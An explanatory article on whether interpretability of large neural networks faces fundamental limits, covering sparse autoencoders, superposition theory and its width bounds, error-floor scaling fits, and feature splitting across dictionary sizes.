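# Where the interpretability of large neural networks might hit a wall

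## What would count as a wall, and where has one been predicted?

Interpretability is the field of AI research that tries to explain how a neural network arrives at its outputs. A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic governed by adjustable numbers called weights, often billions of them. Developers write the training procedure that sets the weights, and they can inspect any weight, but nobody writes the algorithm that the trained network runs. Mechanistic interpretability tries to recover that algorithm by breaking the network into parts. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) defines understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal, such as controlling it.

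Researchers have explained some very small networks in detail, but only parts of large ones. Several have named specific points where work on large networks might stop.

### Activations, features and circuits

Most of these networks are transformers, the design behind ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a list of numbers, and passes the lists through a stack of layers. The list for a token at a given layer is called an activation. Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, has 26 layers and uses 2,304 numbers per token, so each activation is a point in a 2,304-dimensional space.

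The layers share one running list, the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. Each layer makes two additions. An attention step brings in information from other tokens, and a small network called a multilayer perceptron then transforms the result at each token separately. Leaving out a rescaling step, the activation after layer ℓ is

h_ℓ = h_0 + (everything that layers 1 to ℓ have added),

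where h_0 stands for the token itself. This sum, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, explain, is what lets researchers split a computation into contributions from separate parts.

The obvious parts to study would be the individual numbers, or neurons. That mostly fails, because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The field works with features instead. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents and can use, such as "this text is French". In the simplest picture each feature has its own direction in activation space, a fixed list of numbers φ, and an activation is roughly a sum of such directions at various strengths:

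h ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + …

On any one input, most of the strengths α are zero. The fewer that are nonzero, the sparser the representation. Networks also appear to hold more features than they have dimensions, which forces the features' directions to overlap. This is called superposition. Interference is the error that other active features cause in the reading of one feature.

Features matter because activation space is too large to explain region by region. Chris Olah points out in *Interpretability Dreams* (2023) that its volume grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Even if each of Gemma's 2,304 numbers could only be high or low, the number of possible combinations would have 694 digits. If a person can consider features one at a time, explaining a few million of them would be a huge but finite job.

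A circuit is a set of features and the weights between them that carry out a computation. Researchers also describe circuits in terms of larger parts, such as attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention step. The best-known example continues repeated text. One head records, at each token, which token came before it. A second head, in a later layer, finds an earlier position where the preceding token matches the current one, and copies the token at that position.

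### How a sparse autoencoder works

Researchers have to find the directions themselves, usually with a sparse autoencoder (SAE). This is a small second network that they train to rebuild activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned list. The list is called the dictionary, and each entry in it is called a latent.

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, write the standard version in three lines. An encoder takes an activation x, multiplies it by a matrix and sets negative results to zero:

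z = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc)

The result z is the sparse code. It has one entry per latent, typically many times more entries than x has numbers, and most of them should be zero. A decoder then adds up the directions of the active latents in the proportions that the code gives:

x̂ = W_dec z + b_pre

The columns of W_dec are the dictionary, and the b terms are learned offsets. Training adjusts all of these to lower a loss with two parts:

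loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first part is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the total size of the code's entries, and λ sets its weight relative to the first. When λ is near zero, the autoencoder can reconstruct activations well using a dense, unreadable mixture of latents. A high λ makes it use few latents and reconstruct the activations badly. The penalty also shrinks the latents that belong in the sum along with those that don't. Gao and colleagues therefore dropped the penalty and used a variant called TopK, which keeps only the k largest entries of the code, so k fixes the sparsity exactly.

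One such autoencoder has 16 million latents and was trained on activations from GPT-4. To interpret a latent, people or language models read the texts that activate it most and write a label. The training loss doesn't measure meaning, so a latent may or may not match a feature that the network uses.

To test the dictionary, Gao and colleagues put the rebuilt activations back into GPT-4 and measured its performance in two ways. Compared with setting the activations to zero, the dictionary recovered 98.2% of the lost performance. But the altered GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's computing budget. They prefer the second measure because zeroing the residual stream does so much damage that even a poor dictionary scores well by comparison.

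### Three senses of "wall"

People who expect interpretability to hit a wall may mean quite different things, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for another.

In the strictest sense, a wall would mean that no method could recover the information. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, gives a simple case in which two features always occur together, so training on reconstruction alone cannot reliably separate them. Suppose direction u always comes with direction v at the same strength. The data then contain only multiples of u + v, and any other pair of directions with the same sum fits equally well. An input on which one feature appears without the other would settle which pair is right. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review of the theory, notes that proofs that a method finds the true directions rest on explicit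 assumptions or on extra access to the system. Proofs of failure hold within specified models and do not show that every trained dictionary must fail. Anyone who holds the weights can recompute every number in the network, so little about it is hidden outright, but there may be no unique way to divide those numbers into features.

A wall can also be practical, where the information is there but the resources needed to extract it grow so fast that nobody will ever do it. Gao and colleagues found a hint of this. At fixed sparsity, larger language models need larger dictionaries to reach the same error, and the error falls more slowly for them as the dictionary grows.

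The mildest possibility is that only current tools fail. Dead latents, which permanently stop activating during training, were an obstacle that better training methods reduced. Only 12 million of the 34 million latents in an Anthropic dictionary were live, and Gao and colleagues saw up to 90% die when they took no countermeasures. Before they addressed this, a plot of live latents against dictionary size might well have suggested a wall. They then initialized the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and added a loss term that trained dead latents to reconstruct the remaining error. With these changes, 7% of latents were dead in a dictionary of 16 million.

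Barez and colleagues put the field's current limits in this mildest class. Explanations miss some of the pathways behind a behaviour, the methods scale poorly to long outputs, and a correct explanation does not guarantee control. The survey calls these "open challenges but not fundamental barriers" because active research is addressing them, but active research is compatible with any of the three senses.

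### Telling a wall from a slope

Suppose a method has a budget n, such as the number of latents, and leaves an error E. A common description of how the two are related is

E(n) = E_floor + A·n^(−α)

Here A sets the size of the error that the budget can reduce, α sets how fast that error shrinks as the budget grows, and E_floor is the error that remains however large the budget becomes. The method faces a wall at E_floor if that value is above zero, and a slope if it is zero, though even on a slope the budget needed may be impractically large. On a graph with logarithmic axes, a slope is a straight line, and a floor bends the line towards the horizontal. The budget could be computing power or hours of human labour, and the error could be the share of a network's behaviour that an explanation gets wrong.

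Gao and colleagues had not expected an error floor, but adding one to their formula substantially improved the fits. With 50 latents active at a time, their published formula for GPT-4 gives an α of about 0.18 and a floor of about 0.19, on a scale where 1 is the error from always guessing the average activation. Doubling the number of latents then removes about 12% of the reducible error, which is the part above the floor, and halving that error takes about 46 times as many latents. At 16 million latents, the reducible error is roughly 0.08, less than half the floor.

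But such fits are fragile. Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometric Wall*, measured 844 published SAEs covering all 68 layers of two Gemma 2 models. Only six layers had enough dictionary sizes (three or more) to estimate a floor. For the three of those layers in the smaller model, fits without a floor give exponents of 0.12 to 0.23, while fits with a floor give 0.38 to 0.40. The same errors can therefore look like a slow decline that continues indefinitely or a faster one that levels off at a floor. The curve with a floor fit better than three alternatives at five of the six layers. But the largest dictionaries had received relatively little training for their size, and undertraining can produce errors that look like a floor. With only six layers from one family of models, the evidence is only suggestive, and the paper presents it that way.

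A fitted floor also doesn't show what would happen with unlimited latents. Gao and colleagues observe that an infinitely wide dictionary could rebuild every activation perfectly with a single active latent, by having a latent for every direction. Such a dictionary would explain nothing, but its existence means that a sparse dictionary's floor cannot, strictly speaking, be permanent. Zaher and colleagues argue in an appendix that curvature in the activations leaves an error even with unlimited latents, which cannot be right as stated. They conclude more cautiously that extra latents reduce the error only slowly over the sizes anyone can train, and they leave the infinite case open. Covering every direction takes a number of latents that grows exponentially with the number of dimensions the activations occupy. A fitted floor of this kind is therefore evidence that one kind of dictionary would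 need an impractical number of latents to get below it.

A dictionary's error floor measures a mismatch between the form of the method and the shape of the data, so it is not evidence about every method. A straight line cannot fit a parabola exactly, however many points it is fitted to, but a quadratic can with three. In Gao and colleagues' formula, raising the number of active latents from 50 to 192 lowers the floor from 0.19 to 0.17. When Zaher and colleagues trained dictionaries on artificial data, the dictionaries could rebuild exactly flat surfaces almost perfectly, and curvature was the main predictor of the error left at the largest size. To establish a limit on interpretability itself, one would have to show that the floor survives a change of method, or prove that it must.

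### Grades of claim about a feature

Reconstruction error measures how well a method copies activations, but copying them accurately is not enough to explain them. Researchers' claims about the features they find also vary in strength.

The weakest claim is that a feature can be read from the activations. The usual evidence is a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict some property from an activation. This evidence can mislead because a probe can find a feature that the network has not yet computed. In Olah's example, the layers just before an image network's dog-head detector already contain detectors for snouts, fur and eyes, so a probe on those layers will find a "dog head".

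A stronger claim is that the evidence distinguishes the feature's direction from other candidates, and a still stronger one is that changing the feature changes what the network does. One can hold without the other. Researchers have found a direction in the residual stream that steers a language model towards or away from refusing requests. Barez and colleagues caution that other structures may carry refusal as well, so successful steering does not show that this direction is the whole representation or the only one. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) likewise treats uniqueness as a separate question from the type of evidence. According to that paper, a probe supports the claim that refusal is decodable from a layer, while showing that a particular change would have caused a refusal on one run supports a claim about that run. Extending the latter claim to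 other inputs requires a model of the mechanism.

The most demanding claim is that the explanation of a feature predicts cases it was not fitted to. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) shows that a well-supported finding can fall well short of this. It examined attention heads on simple computation prompts and found components that mattered for the behaviour and carried readable information, and the effects of removing them could be undone by restoring them. The roles that this evidence seemed to establish still failed to transfer. Barez and colleagues propose testing this kind of claim directly, by measuring how much more accurately people predict a network's behaviour on unseen inputs with the explanation than without it.

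An obstacle may block one of these claims without affecting the weaker ones. For example, researchers can sometimes read a concept from a network without being able to understand the computation that uses it.

### How the predicted location moved

In *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019), Evan Hubinger reported an early forecast by Olah, who then led an interpretability team at OpenAI. Olah expected very simple models to be easy to interpret and somewhat stronger ones to be harder, because they lack the capacity to express the right concepts and rely on confused ones. Interpretability would then improve until about human level as concepts became crisper, and decline after that as concepts stayed crisp but became increasingly alien to people. Before that final decline, Olah thought complete explanations were possible in principle, somewhat like turning a compiled program back into source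 code, even if the result were as long as the Linux kernel. Hubinger suspected that the final decline came from assuming an unaided human reader.

Olah had little evidence for the curve beyond informal impressions of image classifiers. In a later comment on *Is the “Valley of Confused Abstractions” real?*, a forum post about the dip, he said he had drawn it for a talk in about 2017 as a "vague intuition". He had found a handwritten-digit model with one hidden layer very hard to understand, the 2012 network AlexNet noticeably easier, and the later InceptionV1 easier still. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, objected in the same post that language models do not follow the pattern, since tiny transformers are fairly easy to interpret and large ones harder. Olah offered several other explanations for what he had seen, including quirks of vision models. For language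 models, he thought superposition was the driving force.

By May 2023, superposition had become Olah's main worry. *Interpretability Dreams* presents it as the foundational problem and scalability as the next one. Olah speculated that if researchers could solve both, they might be able to check claims such as "this model will never lie" by going through a complete list of the model's features. But he also saw that there might be too many features to understand, in which case understanding the model would depend on the features having some organisation of their own.

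In October 2023, as Anthropic published its first detailed dictionary of a small language model, Olah wrote that superposition was now mainly an engineering problem. That moved it from a possible impossibility to a question of cost and tools. The following July he listed five further hurdles in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024):

- missing features, which dictionaries fail to extract
- cross-layer superposition, where a network spreads features over several layers
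- attention superposition, where it spreads one attention behaviour over several heads
- interference weights, connections between features that exist only because their directions overlap
- zooming out, or getting from millions of small parts to an account of the whole network

Olah was fairly optimistic about the list because researchers could work on these problems in parallel, whereas superposition had delayed nearly all the work that depended on solving it. But one note in the same update suggested that the vast majority of features might be too rare for dictionaries ever to resolve. In another, Olah wrote that the field would be "back to the drawing board" if representations turned out not to add and scale as the linear picture requires.

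These hurdles, and doubts that other researchers have raised, suggest five possible walls that can now be checked against the evidence. Networks may pack features too densely for anyone to separate them. Features may split endlessly, with each latent in a small dictionary replaced by several narrower ones in a larger dictionary. Networks may store some concepts in a form other than directions. Their computations may be too deep to follow. There may be too many rare features and behaviours to catalogue.

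## Can features that share dimensions be read back out?

The mathematics of superposition is fairly well developed, and it somewhat changes the concern Olah raised in 2023. A network can store an enormous number of overlapping features without much harm, but problems arise when too many of them are active on the same input.

The theory takes the sum of directions from the previous section literally. Place the d feature directions side by side as the columns of a matrix W, and put the features' strengths in a list f. The activation, which has m numbers, is then

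h = Wf = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + f_d w_d

with d larger than m. To read feature i, choose a readout direction v_i and take its dot product with h:

v_i·h = (v_i·w_i) f_i + Σ_{j≠i} (v_i·w_j) f_j

The first term is the signal, and the sum over the other features is the interference. Inactive features add nothing to the interference. The simplest readout uses the feature's own direction, so v_i = w_i. If all directions have length 1, the signal equals f_i, and every other active feature interferes in proportion to its overlap w_i·w_j.

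### The smallest cases

Two features can share a single number. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* gives an example where each feature is independently active with probability p, with value 1 when active and 0 otherwise. The network stores the first feature as +1 and the second as −1, so h = f₁ − f₂. A decoder can estimate f₁ as ReLU(h) and f₂ as ReLU(−h), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Both estimates are correct if at most one feature is active. If both are active, they cancel, so h is 0 and both estimates are wrong.

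That happens with probability p², and the variance of each feature is p(1 − p). The share of a feature's variance that the decoder explains is therefore

R² = 1 − p²/(p(1 − p)) = 1 − p/(1 − p)

This is about 0.99 at p = 0.01 but only 0.57 at p = 0.3. The best linear decoder, which can only rescale h and add a constant, reaches 0.5 whatever p is, because half of the variation in h comes from the other feature and rescaling cannot remove it. A low score from a linear probe therefore doesn't show that a feature is absent. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) uses the term "non-linear superposition" for features that only a non-linear decoder can recover.

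Sharing a dimension reduces the expected squared error because the features are rare. If the network stored the first feature perfectly and ignored the second, the error would be p. With sharing, it is 2p², which is fifty times smaller when p = 0.01.

Networks learn such arrangements during training. In 2022, Anthropic researchers built toy models, small networks that squeeze a known list of features through a narrow layer and rebuild it from that layer's activations, h, as ReLU(Wᵀh + b). The networks kept only the most important features when features were dense, but overlapped the features' directions when they were sparse. The overlapping directions formed opposite pairs on a line, triangles and pentagons in a plane, and tetrahedra in three dimensions.

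In the triangle, three directions lie 120° apart in a plane, so each pair has a dot product of −1/2. If one feature is active at strength 1, the three readouts are 1, −1/2 and −1/2, and a ReLU removes the negative ones. If two are active at strength 1, the readouts are 1/2, 1/2 and −1, so the ReLU leaves the right two features at half their strength. If all three are equally active, the directions sum to zero, so the activation h is the same as when none is active and no decoder can distinguish the two cases.

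This limit is absolute, but it only affects information that the network itself has lost at that point. Later layers receive the same activation at that token in both cases, so they cannot act on the difference either.

### Overlap is cheap until many features are active

Wide layers have room for far more directions than dimensions. The Welch bound, from 1974, gives the least overlap that crowding forces. Among d directions of length 1 in m dimensions, some pair must have a dot product of at least

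√((d − m)/(m(d − 1)))

in absolute size. For a million features in 4,096 dimensions, this comes to about 0.016. Going to ten million features barely changes it.

The bound is a minimum, and real arrangements may overlap more. Random directions in 4,096 dimensions also typically overlap by about 0.016, but the worst of the 500 billion pairs in a set of a million would overlap by roughly 0.11, which is still small. For any fixed limit on overlap, the number of directions that fit grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

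How the overlaps add up matters more. If k other features are as active as the one being read, and their overlaps with the readout are as often positive as negative, most of the interference cancels. The remainder is typically about √(k/m) times the signal, where m is the number of dimensions. In 4,096 dimensions, that is 0.16 times the signal with 100 other active features and 0.49 times with 1,000.

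An interference of 0.16 can produce many false positives because a reader has to check every feature in the dictionary. Suppose a feature counts as active if its readout exceeds half the normal signal, and the interference is normally distributed. With a million features stored and 100 active, about 700 inactive ones would pass the test by accident. With 1,000 active, about 156,000 would, and with 25 active, almost certainly none would.

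Interference depends on how strong the features are as well as how many there are. A single feature at ten times the usual strength causes as much interference as a hundred ordinary ones, so a few very strong features can obscure many weak ones.

### How wide a layer each decoder needs

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, proved limits for a demanding version of the problem, in which one fixed linear map must read every feature to within a set error, whichever k of the d features are active. A width of order k² log d is enough, and a width of order (k²/log k)·log(d/k) is necessary.

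The square comes from sets of k features that all overlap with the readout in the same direction. Their overlaps don't cancel, so the interference grows like k/√m instead of √(k/m). A hundred overlaps of 0.016 with the same sign add up to 1.6, which is more than the signal.

To show that the width is enough, Garg and colleagues choose random directions whose overlaps are all below ε/k, so that any k of them total at most the permitted error ε. Proving that this width is necessary is harder, because readout directions need not match feature directions. In one example, the directions for "cat" and "happy" overlap, but each readout direction is at right angles to the other feature's direction and recovers its own feature perfectly. Their proof therefore uses the table of all dot products v_i·w_j, which has entries near 1 on its diagonal but rank at most m. An earlier theorem implies that such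 a table must have sizeable entries off the diagonal if m is too small. Applying the theorem to every large subset of features, and then counting pairs, shows that some feature must have at least 2k strong interferers. At least k of these interfere with the same sign, so activating them together makes the readout error too large.

Adding an offset and a ReLU to the linear map does not improve this scaling. An ordinary sparse autoencoder's encoder has this form, so the limit applies to it too. In the two-feature example, the ReLU improved the estimates by removing interference on inactive features, but it could not remove interference when both features were active.

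Networks may never meet the unluckiest combinations, though. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, asked only that the readout work with high probability for a given set of active features. With random directions and no noise, it is enough that

m ≥ (2k/ε²) · ln(2d/δ)

where δ is the permitted chance of failure. The width now grows with k instead of k². For a million features, an error of up to half the signal and a 1% chance of failure, 4,096 dimensions are enough for 26 active features. The formula is a guarantee, so slightly more might work in practice.

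Non-linear decoders can do better still. Sparse optimization picks the list f with the smallest total strength among all those that would produce the observed h. Results from compressed sensing, a branch of signal processing, show that with suitable directions this method recovers every combination of k features exactly, at a width of order k log(d/k). The table gives the three scalings for a million features, using natural logarithms and omitting all constants.

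| Decoder | Must work for | Width grows like | k = 10 | k = 100 | k = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One linear map | every combination | k² log d | 1,400 | 140,000 | no saving over one dimension per feature |
| One linear map | a given combination, with high probability | k log d | 140 | 1,400 | 14,000 |
| Sparse optimization | every combination | k log(d/k) | 120 | 920 | 6,900 |

The constants can be large. At the tolerances above, Vompa's formula gives about 15,300 dimensions at k = 100, while the table shows 1,400. The table is therefore more reliable for judging how fast each requirement grows than for estimating how wide a real layer must be.

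Some evidence suggests that better decoders help on real activations. Vompa trained several kinds of sparse autoencoder on Qwen3-4B, an open language model, allowing each 32 active latents. Replacing the model's activations with a standard TopK autoencoder's reconstructions raised prediction loss by 0.100. The increase was 0.041 with matching pursuit, which picks one latent at a time and subtracts its contribution before choosing the next. Another iterative method did worse than TopK, with an increase of 0.132 after 16 rounds of refinement, but both iterative methods beat TopK on an image model. Each autoencoder learned its own dictionary, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the decoder. Still, the results suggest that some of what standard dictionaries lose is due to limits of the tool.

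### Where trained networks may depart from the theory

Real features are unlikely to be random, independent directions. "Christmas" and "December" often occur together, and a network can give them similar directions so that each strengthens the readout of the other. This interference helps on ordinary text, but in "Christmas in July" the usual support is missing and the readout may be wrong. Correlation can therefore make a dictionary look accurate on average while concentrating its errors in unusual combinations, where a researcher would most want an explanation to hold.

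Correlations can also undo the cancellation behind the √(k/m) estimate. If features that tend to be active together also overlap in the same direction, interference approaches k/√m, and the pessimistic row of the table applies. But features that never occur together can share a line without interfering with each other.

Activations may also contain structure that the sum of features leaves out. In the theory, this structure acts as noise, and the same margin of error has to cover both noise and interference. A readout that tolerates 26 active features without noise will therefore tolerate fewer with it. Vompa acknowledges that it is unknown how much language models rely on linearly readable features.

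### Reading a feature is easier than finding it

The theorems above assume that the decoder is given the directions W, which nobody has for a trained network. Identifying W from activations is a separate problem from recovering f once W is known, and solving one does not guarantee solving the other.

In the two-feature example, h is +1 when only the first feature is active, −1 when only the second is, and 0 otherwise. A single feature with three possible values, positive, negative and absent, could produce the same activations with the same frequencies. A researcher could not tell which description is right from the activations alone, however many they collected, and would have to look elsewhere, for instance at which inputs produce h = 0 or at how later layers use the number.

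Sparsity helps because it exposes features one or a few at a time. If a direction often appears nearly alone, a dictionary can learn it from those examples. Features that always occur together, like u and v in the previous section, never provide such examples. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes an analysis of simplified autoencoders in which even the best possible solution to the training problem matches the true features only under stringent sparsity conditions. It also describes how researchers who can choose a system's inputs and observe noisy outputs can, under certain conditions, recover the directions in a sum of functions, even when there are more directions than dimensions. Activation dictionaries normally learn from a fixed sample of text, so they lack the advantage of chosen inputs.

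### Signs of crowding in real models

If language models store many overlapping features, wider models should have less interference between them. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) tested whether this could explain why larger models predict text better. It began with a toy model much like Anthropic's, in which some features are common and others rare, and varied how strongly training pushed the features to overlap.

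With little overlap, the network represented the most common features and dropped the others, so its loss depended on how often the dropped features occurred. With strong overlap, it represented all the features and the loss came from interference. Random directions in m dimensions have a mean squared overlap of 1/m, and the toy model's loss fell at about that rate for a wide range of feature frequencies. The loss also rose roughly in proportion to the average number of active features, in line with the k/m that the simple theory predicts for squared interference.

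Liu and colleagues then examined four families of open language models, with sizes from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. Treating each token in the vocabulary as a feature, they measured the overlaps between token directions in the output head, the final matrix that turns an activation into a prediction. The mean squared overlap fell roughly as 1/m. They also fitted the models' losses as

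L = C/m^α + (a part that does not depend on size)

and obtained α = 0.91 ± 0.04, close to the predicted value of 1. On this fit, doubling a model's width removes about 47% of the part of the loss that depends on size.

The match is encouraging but indirect evidence that real models overlap their features heavily. Tokens are only a small and unusual subset of a model's features, and the output head is only one of its matrices. Larger models in these families are deeper as well as wider, and the toy model leaves out the transformer layers. Other mechanisms can produce a loss that falls as 1/m. The study does not measure the number of features active in a real activation, which determines whether they can be read.

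Some dictionary latents are active very often. These dense latents might be accidents of how the dictionary was trained, or they might reflect features that are themselves dense. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) studied latents that are active on more than 10% of tokens, mostly in Gemma 2 2B. For one of the model's last layers, they removed the directions spanned by a dictionary's dense latents from the activations and trained a new dictionary on what was left. The new dictionary had almost no dense latents. When they instead removed the directions spanned by an equal number of ordinary latents, the dense ones came back. Density therefore comes at least mostly from the activations themselves.

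Many dense latents form pairs that point in nearly opposite directions. A latent can only be positive or zero, so a dictionary needs two latents to describe one quantity that takes both signs. These pairs show the ambiguity of the two-feature example in a real model, though a single signed quantity seems the more natural reading here.

Sun and colleagues could explain some of the dense latents. Some track the position of a token in its sentence or paragraph, some respond to nouns, verbs and other content words, and some make the model more likely to predict tokens that begin with a particular letter. One pair affects how confident the model's predictions are. These properties matter for nearly every token, so it makes sense that the latents are active so often.

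A stranger group of latents seems to change meaning from one document to another. One pair tracked casino facts and the search for a buyer in one document, and healthcare and a press conference in another. When the researchers pushed the model along directions like these, it tended to continue with the topic the latent had tracked in that document. For eleven such pairs, a language model judge failed to match 2–5% of the continuations to a latent when it saw examples from the same document, and 53–80% when it saw examples from other documents. Researchers usually try to give a latent a fixed label, which would miss most of what these directions do.

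More than half of the dense latents remain unexplained. Sun and colleagues suspect that some are noisy mixtures of sparse features. They also point out that because dense latents are so often active together, a dictionary may recover the right subspace but the wrong directions within it.

However, dense latents do not show that the layer is overcrowded. The tested layer has only about 100 of them in a dictionary of 16,384 latents. Even if each had its own dimension, together they would take up less than 5% of the model's 2,304 dimensions. But they add at least ten active latents to the average token, which is a large share of the total if a linear readout can recover only a few dozen at once.

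The number of dense latents also depends on the training method. *Features that Make a Difference* (2024) compared dictionaries that all averaged 32 active latents per token. Those trained using the language model's gradients had more latents active on over 10% of tokens than the other types, but fewer moderately common ones. Their median latent was active on 0.24% of tokens, compared with 0.43% for TopK dictionaries and 1.10% for a third method. A dictionary's activity pattern is therefore an unreliable measure of how dense the network's own features are.

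### What would settle the question

Whether features that share dimensions can be read back out depends mainly on how many are active on a typical token and how strongly. Researchers cannot measure this directly with a dictionary, because they set the number of active latents themselves. Gao and colleagues chose 50 and 192 for GPT-4, but those choices are little evidence of how many features GPT-4 had active.

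The estimates above suggest rough thresholds for a layer with 4,096 dimensions and a million features. A simple linear readout should recover about 25 active features if they have similar strength and nearly random directions. With 100 active, it makes many mistakes, but sparse optimization might still work. The scaling k log(d/k) reaches 4,096 at about 550 active features, and a realistic constant would probably lower that to a few hundred. Evidence that thousands of comparably strong features are usually active would therefore confirm that they can't all be recovered from one layer's activations.

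The number may not be so high, because the next layer also begins by applying linear maps to the activation. Any feature it uses in one step must therefore be linearly readable to whatever accuracy the layer needs. Features too crowded for the network to use would not affect its behaviour. This argument has gaps, since a layer may need a much less accurate reading than an explanation does, and several layers together could decode features iteratively, which a single linear map cannot do. Computing new features from overlapping ones raises further difficulties, which a later section covers.

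Researchers could test whether interference limits interpretability by fitting readouts on ordinary text, then checking whether they stay accurate on inputs that combine many known features in ways that rarely occur together. If they did at realistic feature densities, that would rule out interference as the barrier. If linear readouts failed but a non-linear decoder using the same directions succeeded, the obstacle would be today's encoders.

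## Does feature splitting ever stop?

The estimates in the previous section assumed a fixed list of features, but the list depends on the dictionary's size. A small dictionary may have one latent that activates on mathematical text. A larger one trained on the same activations may have separate latents for algebra and geometry, and none for mathematics as a whole. Researchers call this feature splitting. In dictionaries that Anthropic published in 2023, a latent for base64, a way of writing data as text, split into separate latents for letters, digits and encoded ASCII characters. If latents always split further as dictionaries grow, no dictionary will be a complete list of a network's features.

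### Why a larger dictionary gains by splitting

Suppose a network stores "mathematics", "algebra" and "geometry" along perpendicular directions m, a and g, each of length 1. Every mathematical text is about either algebra or geometry, but not both, and the two are equally common. The activation is then m + a for algebra and m + g for geometry. The table compares four dictionaries on these texts, with every latent's direction rescaled to length 1.

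| Latents in the dictionary | Active per text | Total strength | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| m | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| m + a/2 + g/2 | 1 | 1.22 | 0.5 |
| m, a and g | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| m + a and m + g | 1 | 1.41 | 0 |

The last two dictionaries both rebuild the activations perfectly, but the one that matches the network's three features needs two active latents per text, while the split one needs one. The usual sparsity penalty is 1.41λ for the split dictionary and 2λ for the other. A TopK dictionary has no sparsity penalty, but splitting frees one of its k active latents to represent something else, which lowers the error. Either way, training favors the split dictionary, which has no latent for "mathematics", only a component that its two latents share.

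*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) shows more generally that dictionary learning recovers features stably when switching one off doesn't change the range of values the others can take. Features in a hierarchy break this condition. For example, when the mathematics feature is off, the algebra feature must be off too.

The same incentive can join unrelated features in a single latent. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six latents, one for each colour and one for each shape, needs two of them to describe a blue square. A dictionary with nine can have a latent for every combination, so it needs only the "blue square" latent.

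### Three explanations

Splitting could have at least three causes, with different consequences for interpretability:

- The network may have a definite list of fine-grained features that dictionaries are still too small to reach. Splitting would then stop at some size.
- The network may have a hierarchy with no privileged level, in which "mathematics", "algebra" and "linear algebra" are equally real. The size of the dictionary would then only determine how finely it divides them.
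- The training method may be dividing things that the network treats as one.

Different latents may split for different reasons, and some splitting comes from latents that tile a curve, which the next section covers.

The method can produce splitting by itself. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes an artificial case that Makelov and colleagues built from two round clouds of points in 100 dimensions. The data have two true features and no finer structure, yet a dictionary of 1,000 randomly constructed latents has a lower loss than the best dictionary of two for every sparsity penalty up to about 7. So a falling loss doesn't show that the extra latents correspond to anything. Makelov and colleagues also found that a dictionary for GPT-2 small, an early open language model, had spread a simple two-valued property over at least ten latents. Each was active on a small set of prompts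 with no evident common meaning.

A stronger sparsity penalty can sometimes stop feature splitting. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) trained networks with 64 hidden neurons on a task that limits how many meaningful features there can be. With a strong enough penalty, the number of features levelled off as the dictionary grew to 16 times the width of the hidden layer, but it kept rising when the penalty was weak. Nobody knows the true number of features in a language model, so researchers have no known limit to check a penalty against.

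### Taking dictionaries apart

To measure how much of a larger dictionary is new and how much only divides up old latents, Leask and colleagues trained eight dictionaries on one layer of GPT-2 small, with sizes from 768 to 98,304 latents. In a procedure they call SAE stitching, they inserted a latent from a larger dictionary into a smaller one and measured the reconstruction error. The error falls if the latent carries information that the smaller dictionary lacked. It rises if the smaller dictionary already represented the latent's information, because the reconstruction then counts it twice.

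Testing every combination would take too long, so they sort latents with a rule of thumb based on cosine similarity, the dot product of two directions after rescaling both to length 1. A latent counts as new if its similarity to every direction in the smaller dictionary is below 0.7. Otherwise they call it a reconstruction latent, meaning that it reworks directions already in the smaller dictionary. By this rule, 657 of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest dictionary are new relative to the smallest, and the other 879 are reconstruction latents.

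One of the new latents activates on the phrase "make sure". Its similarity to the nearest directions in the smaller dictionary is only about 0.3. The smaller dictionary's squared error is 3.29 on inputs where this latent is active and 2.70 on other inputs. The larger dictionary's error is also higher when the latent is active, but the increase is only half as large.

The researchers had to remove a reconstruction latent's counterparts before inserting it, so they linked similar latents across the two dictionaries and exchanged each linked group as a whole. They moved step by step from the dictionary of 768 latents to one of 12,288 by adding new latents and then exchanging groups. Both operations lowered the error on average, and the exchanges also reduced the number of active latents, as expected from the algebra example.

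Larger dictionaries capture new information, but they also represent old information more sparsely. The smallest dictionary was unsurprisingly incomplete, since it had no more latents than the layer has dimensions. The exact counts also depend on the similarity threshold, because similarities vary continuously. Leask and colleagues lowered the threshold to 0.4 for two Gemma 2 2B dictionaries.

Some reconstruction latents resembled several latents in the smaller dictionary, which suggested they were combinations. To take them apart, the researchers trained a second autoencoder, called a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 directions of one of the larger dictionaries. The meta-SAE rebuilt each direction from an average of about four of its 2,304 meta-latents. A latent for Albert Einstein broke up into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with a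 capital E.

Given only the descriptions of a latent's meta-latents, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent out of five in 73% of 1,000 cases, compared with 20% for guessing. The meta-latents also resemble the latents of an ordinary dictionary of similar size. When Leask and colleagues replaced each meta-latent's direction with the closest one from such a dictionary, the reconstructions became only slightly worse.

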